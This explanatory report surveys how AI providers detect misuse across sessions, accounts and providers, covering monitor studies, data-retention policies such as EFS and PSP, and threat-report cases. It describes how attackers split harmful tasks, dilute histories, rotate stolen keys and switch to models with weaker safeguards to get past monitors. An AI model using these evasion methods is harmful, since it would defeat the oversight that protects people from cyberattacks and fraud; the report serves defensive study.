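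When the monitors mistimed a flag, they usually flagged too early. The monitor that judged the aim of the tasks caught 96% of split tasks, but only 17% of its first flags fell in the window. Most of its early flags fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, and the researchers' rules give no credit for flags there. When the researchers allowed a margin of four messages before the window, the share of flags counted as in time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. Many of the 21 early flags they read concerned preparatory steps, though in one case the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point.

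An early flag does little damage if it only queues the conversation for review. If it ends the conversation automatically, the provider has cut off a customer based on a prediction and will have little evidence to justify the decision if the customer appeals.

On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful happened, but a provider investigating the customer might still want them.

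The 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for a large provider. The researchers picked the best threshold for timing on the same transcripts they used for scoring, and picking it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's in-window share for split tasks by about 12 points on average. The windows are somewhat uncertain too, because language models decided where they open, and two models that labelled the same 40 transcripts chose exactly the same message in 27.

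### One account over time

If a customer closes a conversation and opens another a week later, a sequential monitor starts again with an empty history, so the provider has to keep a record for the account.

Brown and colleagues compared two ways of recording an account's prompts, using simulated accounts with 10 to 400 past prompts. The first was a rolling window of the most recent prompts, always fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of an account's prompts were harmful, but failed when most were harmless, because the harmful ones soon dropped out of the window. The second kept up to 30 of the prompts that a guard model had scored as most suspicious, whatever their age, and a second model judged the account from those prompts.

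Classifying these prompts together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard 3. A provider therefore probably needs a fairly capable model to benefit from an account's history. Even then, false alarms rose sharply when harmful prompts made up a small share of that history.

Isak and Dressman's monitor keeps a list of the attack components each customer has obtained, instead of keeping the prompts. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the AI's answers and marks the components they gave the customer. The marks are permanent, and the monitor flags an account once it has a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Repeated requests and small talk add no marks, so they can't dilute the evidence as they would dilute a score. The customer's stated reasons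 don't count either, because the model reads only the answers.

They tested three monitors on 336 constructed cases:

| What the monitor judged | Flags that were right | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 messages most similar to known attack components | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| The running list of components | About 95% | 75.0% |

Adding either the list or the 20-message memory made a large difference. The choice between them mattered much less, since the difference of three percentage points amounts to about five attacks if half of the cases were attacks. But the list lost less recall when the researchers filled an account's history with 25 copies of one session, falling from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message memory fell from 59% to 43%.

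The share of correct flags was high in the study, but it would be lower in real traffic, where misuse is much rarer. Given that half of the study's cases were harmful, the results imply a false-positive rate between 3% and 4%. That rate could rise over the years because marks on the list are permanent, and a web developer may eventually collect most of the components of some attack through ordinary work. The list also can't detect an attack that no expert has described, and the study covers only two types of attack, phishing and an incendiary device.

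*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives some evidence on how well rereading the complete log works. The study uses two sets of 54 scenarios, in which agents work under a company's rules and someone spreads a violation over many sessions. In the harder set, a model had reworded the messages to sound more innocent. Recall fell by about half on that set when each session was judged alone. It fell by about as much when a Claude model was given the complete log at once, even though the log fitted easily within the model's context limit. Only keeping a memory of the 50 most informative fragments avoided this drop.

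That result supports the kind of ranked memory that Isak and Dressman criticise. Both studies are small, and Azarafrooz used one family of models with first-draft prompts, so it's too early to say which kind of memory is better. The researchers agree that judging each session separately misses a lot of misuse.

These experiments used constructed histories rather than following real customers for months, and "over time" means over many sessions. Real customers change jobs and share accounts with colleagues, and nobody has published how often these monitors would flag them.

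### Several accounts

A customer who opens a second account starts a second record. The provider can merge the two records if a payment card or an address links them. Otherwise, it has only the content of the requests to link them by.

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for finding patterns across conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings around central points. Another model gives each group a title and a summary, and the system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

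With Clio, the analyst doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. One such article looks like ordinary marketing copy, but the spam becomes noticeable when hundreds of accounts produce the same formula. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio's groups matched the true topics 94% of the time, although this measures how well it sorts topics, not how much misuse it finds.

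Clio would probably miss a customer who splits the planning of a network break-in into three requests from two accounts. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations so that its summaries don't expose individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. The three requests would either be discarded with a small group or be grouped with thousands of legitimate requests about network administration. Clio's published results also exclude all API customers.

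Much of the work since then has used Clio for other purposes or tried to make it more private. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used it to sort Claude conversations by occupation. *Urania* (2025) added differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be almost the same if any one conversation were missing. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) computes private statistics first and uses the language model only to put them into words. These guarantees protect customers, but they limit what such systems can do about misuse, because an output that barely changes when one person's conversation is removed can't reveal that person's plan.

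*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a research system that uses similarity to block requests directly and assumes that the provider has no usable account data. The system uses a small model trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even when they seem to have little in common. It compares each new request with all the earlier ones in its database, whoever sent them, and blocks the request if it falls close enough to one of them. A second, untrained model recognises near-copies of old requests and repeats the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't look like a coordinated attack.

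TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A sequential monitor with a fixed window blocked over 10% of harmless requests on the same mixed traffic. In one test, TwinGate's first block came on average at the second or third part, after the customer had received one or two answers.

TwinGate also needs a lot of memory. One graphics processor held about 6 million past requests, and a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would reach that limit in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar entries let the system work almost as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, but detecting a plan carried out over weeks would still require a far larger database.

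Later work is less encouraging about accounts that the provider can't link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defensive policies in this setting, including one based on TwinGate. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) classifies single sessions by features such as how refusals accumulate and how regularly requests arrive, but leaves patterns across accounts out of scope. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking payment details, devices or addresses instead of user names, but haven't tested this.

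### Several providers

No monitor in these experiments had records from more than one company. Isak and Dressman expect a task to be harder to stop if each part goes to the model worst at recognising it, but they sent all the parts of a task to models from one family.

Suppose the five misusers in the first example send two of the four parts to each of two providers, and 1,000 honest customers at each provider ask for the same pair. Even with a perfect record of every account, each provider would put the chance of misuse at only about 0.5%. Seeing all four parts would raise it to 20%, but the two providers would have to compare their customers or requests to do that, and a customer may use a different name and card at each provider.

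## Monitoring when the provider may not keep the content

A monitor needs some record of past requests to judge them together with new ones. Many businesses do not let an AI provider keep that record. A law firm has to control who sees its clients' privileged documents, and a bank may have promised its customers that no outside company will hold their account details. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly took opposing positions on this in 2026, but by the end of the year both offered systems in which the customer can store the text while software searches it for misuse.

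### What zero data retention removes

OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which can include customers' text, for no more than 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers that OpenAI approves can choose one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and answers out of these logs but doesn't affect the rest of the service, so a feature that saves responses still does. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps this text out of the logs, and it overrides the setting that saves responses.

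ZDR does not cover features that need storage to work. If a ZDR customer uploads a file or submits a batch of requests to run overnight, OpenAI may still store the file or the requests.

Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic's older version of zero data retention (ZDR), the company does not store prompts or answers after it returns the response, but it keeps the scores its classifiers give them so that it can enforce its rules. However, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, if an automated system flags a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even under ZDR.

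A zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer who openly asks Claude for ransomware could therefore leave both a high score and the text, while one who splits a network break-in into three ordinary requests would leave three low scores and no text to review. Most platform-level signals remain available under ZDR because they contain no customer text.

Images of child sexual abuse are an exception to all of OpenAI's arrangements. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and keeps any image that its classifier flags so that a person can review it. US law requires the company to report apparent cases. On Bedrock, AWS may block the request, store and review the flagged material solely to decide whether it shows abuse, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. This check needs no history because one image can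 be enough evidence, but it doesn't help the provider detect a plan spread over many requests.

### From required retention to customer storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform that offered these models, but it changed nothing for businesses without zero data retention (ZDR), whose text Anthropic could already keep.

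Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of attack as reasons for retaining data. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Espionage and data extortion can involve many different requests. The second kind is the stronger reason, because a provider could probably spot best-of-N jailbreaking, a burst of several hundred refused requests, from saved scores alone.

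On 12 June, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export-control directive. According to InfoQ, customers who had allowed data sharing across a whole account to try the models then had to restore the stricter setting themselves, because the withdrawal did not undo the permission.

OpenAI answered on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and acknowledged that OpenAI's existing ZDR systems checked each interaction separately. But it argued that requiring customers to let providers keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' obligations. The post did not name Anthropic, though Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data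 logs* (2026) compared the two companies in its headline.

Anthropic revised its enterprise data retention policy on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud account. The company says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers and talked to every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

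Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. On Bedrock, AWS set this to run until 31 December. This is in tension with Anthropic's argument, in the same announcement, that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic may have judged that a large, familiar bank was unlikely to plan a cyberattack. But Anthropic also warns there that criminals steal credentials from such customers, and a thief using them would have been covered by ZDR too.

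*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 25 November that EFS had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow.

OpenAI had promised to start rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists PSP as a retention option and refers to a white paper and a setup guide, so OpenAI appears to have released both documents and opened the system to at least some approved customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

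PSP comes in two forms. In "ZDR with PSP", the customer has to set up its own storage. In "Private Retention with PSP", previously called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores encrypted text on machines it manages. The second form is not always the customer's choice, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a model from ordinary ZDR for a specific customer by written notice.

### From a stored request to a flag

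The table compares what happens under both forms of PSP and under the zero-retention form of EFS when a customer's requests look suspicious only if software reads them together.

| | PSP, customer's storage | PSP, OpenAI's storage | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Infrastructure the customer controls | Machines OpenAI manages | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer, if it sets up its own key |
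| What the software reads | Related interactions | Related interactions, from stored text that may be only flagged content and a sample | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider learns from a flag | Category and severity | Category and severity | Anthropic's announcement mentions only a flag to the customer |
| Who reviews the text | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI if the law requires it | The customer |
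| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not specified in the announcement |

Customer-held keys stop a provider's employees from opening stored files, but some machine still has to decrypt the text before the monitoring software can read it. The customer has to trust that only the agreed software runs on that machine.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses technical ways to support that trust. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot see into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because a provider has to change its detectors as attacks change, and after each change the software is no longer the version the customer last checked.

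It is less clear who can decrypt text on OpenAI's machines. In the August preview, OpenAI promised keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI staff cannot copy. The newer documentation describes the logs as encrypted and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer had the key, OpenAI would need either the customer's help or some other way to read the text to carry out a legally required review.

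This form may also store too little to reveal a plan spread out over time. For its Decisions API, which follows the same policy as its main Responses API, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. Suppose the sample is a random 10% of requests and none of the three parts of the network break-in triggers a flag. The chance that the sample contains all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. OpenAI could be much more likely to keep all three if it sampled whole accounts or used a very low threshold for flags.

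EFS keeps what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data" in the customer's storage. Automated systems search it for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a Safety Case, a report without prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from storage or feed it into its existing alert software, then look up the original exchanges.

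On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's service, the cloud company runs the whole process and the text stays in its environment. Anthropic's staff are no better able to notice a suspicious customer there than before.

Separate storage also makes it harder to link activity across customers. The hacktivist who rotated among many stolen API keys sent a little traffic through each owner's account. Anthropic says it wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", and customer-held storage allows this for the accounts of one company. To find the hacktivist from the text, the software would have to compare content stored by 50 companies, each under its own encryption key. It is unclear from the published descriptions of EFS whether the software can do this. Saved scores and network addresses might still reveal the connection, but clustering the content requires having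 it in one place.

### An honest firm with a stolen key

If the Dublin software firm uses Claude through EFS, the requests that the thief in Brazil starts sending on Saturday morning should lead EFS to produce a Safety Case. There are thousands of them, all from a new country and all asking for copies of a bank's login page.

The firm is well placed to review it. Its staff can open the stored requests and see that the firm has no banking client, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic would have had to ask. They also learn what the thief asked for, which the default Azure log would not have shown.

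Timing is the main weakness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now owns the alert queue. If a case arrives at noon on Saturday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, a thief sending about 900 requests an hour will send another 40,000 in that time. A bank with a night shift would probably replace the key within the hour.

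With PSP, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity, so OpenAI could act over the weekend, but without reading the requests. If it knew only that the alert concerned severe cyber misuse, it might suspend the firm instead of just the stolen key. The firm could at least appeal without giving up any secrets, because the requests that would clear it came from the thief.

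An API key that can only call a model does not give an intruder access to the firm's storage, but an intruder who controlled the firm's whole cloud account might be able to delete both the stored text and the Safety Case before anyone read them. Logs held by the provider would survive that attack, which is an advantage of the older arrangement. The customer can reduce the risk by keeping the records in a separate account that few employees can change.

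### When the suspect reviews the flag

Suppose a small company sells security testing but actually breaks into its targets' networks. Its employees spread the work over several accounts and weeks. The monitor detects the pattern and produces an accurate alert.

EFS sends that alert to the company. The person who opens it may have planned the break-in, in which case they have no reason to do anything except close it. The alert might even help the company avoid detection, because it could change how it divides the work and see whether the alerts stop. PSP has the same problem, since its customers get the full alert. One customer Anthropic quotes praised EFS for giving it control over what happens after a flag, which is reasonable for an honest company, but a company planning a break-in would want the same control.

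OpenAI, by contrast, also gets a signal that it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's announcement says that the customer's people "take it from there". It does not say whether Anthropic learns that a case exists, or what happens if the customer repeatedly ignores cases. Anthropic's retention rules would allow it to keep flagged text under a ZDR arrangement, but they do not say explicitly whether this applies to EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text reaches the customer's storage.

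OpenAI's signal is weak evidence for a ban. A flagged company can say that it had permission to test the network. OpenAI cannot check this against the requests unless the company shares them, and it could share only the harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 flagged companies are guilty and OpenAI asks all 100 to explain themselves. Of the 80 innocent companies, 72 send something that clears them, and 6 of the guilty ones do too, by carefully choosing what to send. That leaves 22 companies without a good explanation, 14 of them guilty.

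A company that fails to clear itself therefore has about a 64% chance of being guilty. That is well above the original 20%, but below the 80% needed for a suspension if a wrongful suspension does four times as much harm as a missed case. The real figure could be lower, because companies choose ZDR when they have text they are not allowed to share. A law firm, for example, might refuse to explain itself for the same reason it asked for ZDR.

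The provider still has several powers that do not depend on reading the stored text:

- It can refuse a single harmful request while the customer waits for the answer. A well-divided plan would mostly get past this.
- It can see account, payment and usage records, which might connect the company to one it has banned before.
- It can choose who gets these arrangements. OpenAI requires approval for ZDR, and Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations. A shell company registered last month should find it hard to qualify, although a corrupt employee at a bank would already be inside.
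- It can demand an explanation. AWS emails a customer when its detectors find a possible violation, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply.

OpenAI has a stronger option, called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI has to warn the customer in writing first, so the company that breaks into networks would have time to finish elsewhere. The content OpenAI then reads may not include the requests that first raised suspicion, which would still be in the company's own storage if it had not deleted them.

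### The argument over retention

The privacy case against retention is strongest where a firm's own rules limit who may see a document. Anthropic's customers gave drug-safety reports, non-public information and privileged legal material as examples. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to store personal data if they have a lawful basis and protect it, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too broad when it reports that storing such data violates the GDPR. Anthropic makes a more convincing practical point, that a bank has to notify its customers, change contracts and arrange audits before it can let one more company hold its data.

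False alarms make the privacy problem worse. At the hypothetical provider whose monitor flagged about 1,100 harmless cases for each real one, reviewers would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's documents. They would probably see toxicology reports from drug companies more often than holiday bookings.

Anthropic replied that employees cannot read retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless it was flagged, so a false alarm can keep a confidential document in storage longer. These rules address the worry about curious employees, but access controls do not help a firm whose policies forbid outsiders to see the document at all.

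Neither side disputes that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and the safety argument for keeping text starts from this point. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes it in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Isak and Dressman's monitor caught far more attacks once it had a record of earlier sessions, and that is a large gain to give up for privacy.

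But their monitor needed a record of one customer, and the software would work the same regardless of whose disk held it. Storing the record with the customer could in principle keep most of that gain. The provider would lose the ability to read a suspect's text without the suspect's cooperation, and perhaps the ability to follow one attacker across several companies. Whether those losses matter much depends on how often the customer is the attacker. Neither company's announcement gives that figure or the amount of misuse its monitor catches that single-request checks miss.

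For honest customers, the main burden of EFS is extra work. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing and moving the data. Anthropic also refuses new batch jobs under EFS and does not run sessions of its hosted agents. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the work of investigating misuse to the customer instead of removing it. A large bank can give the alerts to the people it already employs to investigate its own staff, but a clinic with ten employees may have nobody who knows how to handle a Safety Case.

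## What published investigations show

Providers publish threat reports that describe operations their investigators found and stopped, but they do not publish how much misuse they miss. They write the reports mainly to warn other companies and governments, so readers have to pick out the evidence about detection from long accounts of malware, propaganda and fraud. The reports are still the best public record of how providers monitor real customers.

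### Ordinary requests in enormous numbers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make a smaller one that costs less to run. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company uses it to covertly copy another company's model on an industrial scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers since February.

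A customer who collects millions of Claude's answers to train a competing model breaks Anthropic's rules, but a monitor cannot detect this from any single answer. For example, one request might ask Claude to fix a bug, and the corrected program would be harmless.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is roughly 860 per account, which one programmer running a coding agent all day might also generate.

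The requests covered many tasks, including software engineering, but each included the same added prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Students and teachers also ask for written-out reasoning, but thousands of supposedly unrelated customers would not all use identical words, so the repeated prompt was probably among the clearest signs that one organisation was behind the accounts. Hashing each whole prompt would have missed the repetition because the task changed every time, so a monitor would have had to compare passages within the prompts.

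Other campaigns spread their traffic much more thinly. The last column assumes that the accounts shared the work equally:

| Developer, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
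| Moonshot, passing on customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A volume limit would not catch an account that sends six requests a day. Reading the requests would not have helped much in Moonshot's case either, because real customers wrote them. According to Anthropic, these customers thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model, but Moonshot silently forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. A reviewer who read the engineer's requests would have learned a lot about the engineer's employer without finding any sign of Moonshot's involvement.

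Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also forwarded its customers' requests, and counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

### How Anthropic connected the accounts

Anthropic starts with metadata, or platform-level signals, to find accounts that belong to proxy resellers. The first pool it links to Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Many honest people use one of these for privacy, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for thousands of accounts using all three.

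Metadata can link accounts without revealing who runs them. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation responsible before it acts, so that it can ban all of that organisation's accounts at once. However, the campaign continues during the investigation.

Attributing requests to a company is also harder than linking accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all of the network's traffic to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's share. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but an outsider would need the underlying traffic to check how it divided the totals.

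Classifiers built to recognise extraction attempts add evidence from the text of requests. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, so the classifiers' results inform a judgement about the whole set. Without that context, a classifier that flagged every request for step-by-step reasoning would also flag many ordinary requests for homework help.

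Anthropic requires identity checks when it already has signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or access from a country it does not serve. The customer must then prove who they are or lose the account. This spares most honest customers the trouble, but it depends on an earlier signal. Bots can also complete identity checks, as they did in the fraud account factory that Anthropic found elsewhere.

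Some copying happens through accounts the copier doesn't control. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used an intermediary that logged and sold their conversations. Anthropic could examine every request in those transcripts without finding SenseTime, though SenseTime also used Claude to write its training pipeline, which may have revealed its involvement.

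Anthropic has therefore also tried to make undetected copying less useful. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, so training another model on a stolen transcript is less effective. But stronger protection on one model can push misuse towards another. Anthropic observed Zhipu switch from Claude Fable to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu's staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

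Google found a smaller campaign through a similar pattern. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. That is about as many as 50 minutes of Alibaba's peak traffic. The analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

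### The accused companies and outside support

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes none of the companies that Anthropic accused. It does mention some outside support, noting that three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week as Anthropic's report. However, the agencies may have relied partly on records from the American companies.

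Anthropic also competes with the companies it names and has a commercial interest in describing their models as copies. This is a good reason to want someone else to check its counts, though it does not make them wrong.

### Clues from outside the model

Besides Gemini's logs, Google's analysts use investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response unit, and their own research on malware and criminal groups. Several of Google's most striking cases came from these other sources.

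The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 tracker, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", was exploit_agent. This system compares a program's code before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it on machines that have not installed the update. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the evidence came from a staging server the operators had left exposed. The server held their scripts, along with data stolen from victims.

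The clues on the server were quite ordinary: comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google did not name a group or state. The server connected to several companies' models and to models running locally. Each company's logs could have contained part of the activity, but no provider would have logged what the local models did.

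In another case, Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the attack code. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a script that criminals planned to use to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of code written by a language model. Google does not believe that the criminals used Gemini, so Gemini's logs would not have helped. Google worked with the tool's developer to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

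A provider can also detect misuse by tracing malware back to its own service. In September 2025, Google found samples of malware it calls HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini through the API and uses the result to download more malware. Google judged that the prompt would probably not look malicious on its own. The samples provided the missing context, and because the prompt is fixed, investigators could in principle search the logs for other copies of it.

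Break-ins at customers leave different evidence. SecurityBrief US, citing Google's September tracker, describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to get into a victim's cloud account, turned on AI services and sought higher quotas for graphics hardware. An audit log can record these administrative changes even if nobody logs prompts. SiliconANGLE describes a case from the same tracker in which an attacker's traffic left through the victim's own network addresses and looked legitimate. Network addresses would be a poor way to detect misuse in such cases.

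### Matching an answer to its use

Investigators have much stronger evidence when they can match a model's answer to something that happened later. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, and disabled the group's assets. The prompts alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a recruiter or journalist might also look up email addresses.

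OpenAI made a similar match in an influence operation it described in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six X posts, each from a different account, whose text matched a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT account. Finding this link required comparing the posts with the ChatGPT output, because X could see six apparently unrelated accounts while OpenAI could see one customer writing comments.

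This method needs a public result or a company willing to share what it can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. OpenAI can't find a private message to a fraud victim unless the victim, or the company that carried the message, reports it. This is why a lead from WhatsApp was useful in helping OpenAI find a scam operation in Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations.

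### Operators who explained themselves

Several groups took care over what they published but not over what they told the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used the accounts to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material.

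The centre's publications would have been poor evidence of misuse. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the material appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A classifier for AI-written propaganda would therefore have detected little. A progress report to a boss would be better evidence, because it has to explain what the boss is paying for. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities.

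Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that described a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI learned of these operations by keeping and reading the editing requests.

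OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the investigation of another Russian campaign began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. The operators connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written their English posts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). One of them also repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of a Telegram channel named "American Observer". Together, these requests fit a plan to hide the campaign's origin, though either one alone could come from an emigrant with a blog.

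The think tank's website dates from February 2025, and OpenAI announced the bans in August 2026. There is no evidence that ChatGPT wrote the articles on the site, and the operators may have started using it long after the site launched, so the 18-month gap does not show how long the accounts went undetected.

A single technical detail can change how investigators interpret a request. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to build software for managing a fleet of network devices, which could have been for a commercial VPN. Google's analysts noticed that the code sent traffic through three relays, while a VPN usually uses one, and concluded that the group was probably building a network to hide its attacks. A general-purpose monitor might well not have flagged the code.

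Content monitoring caught some groups more directly. UNC795, based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research for intrusions. Its attempts to build forbidden tools triggered Google's safety systems, and Google disabled its assets.

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the account's connections revealed more than its text. The account, created from a randomly generated email address, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced its logins to proxies also used by a banned account farm, and found that the account was a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had taken about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's biology classifier did not block the work, which also had ordinary scientific uses.

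The official reason for a ban can hide this difference. In two cases of toxin research, Anthropic banned the accounts because they connected from regions it does not serve. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through by design, so the bans are not evidence that content monitoring worked.

### 832 banned accounts

Striking cases cannot show what is common, so a larger dataset is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had identified the accounts. The researchers included only those with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking methods, so the total number banned was higher.

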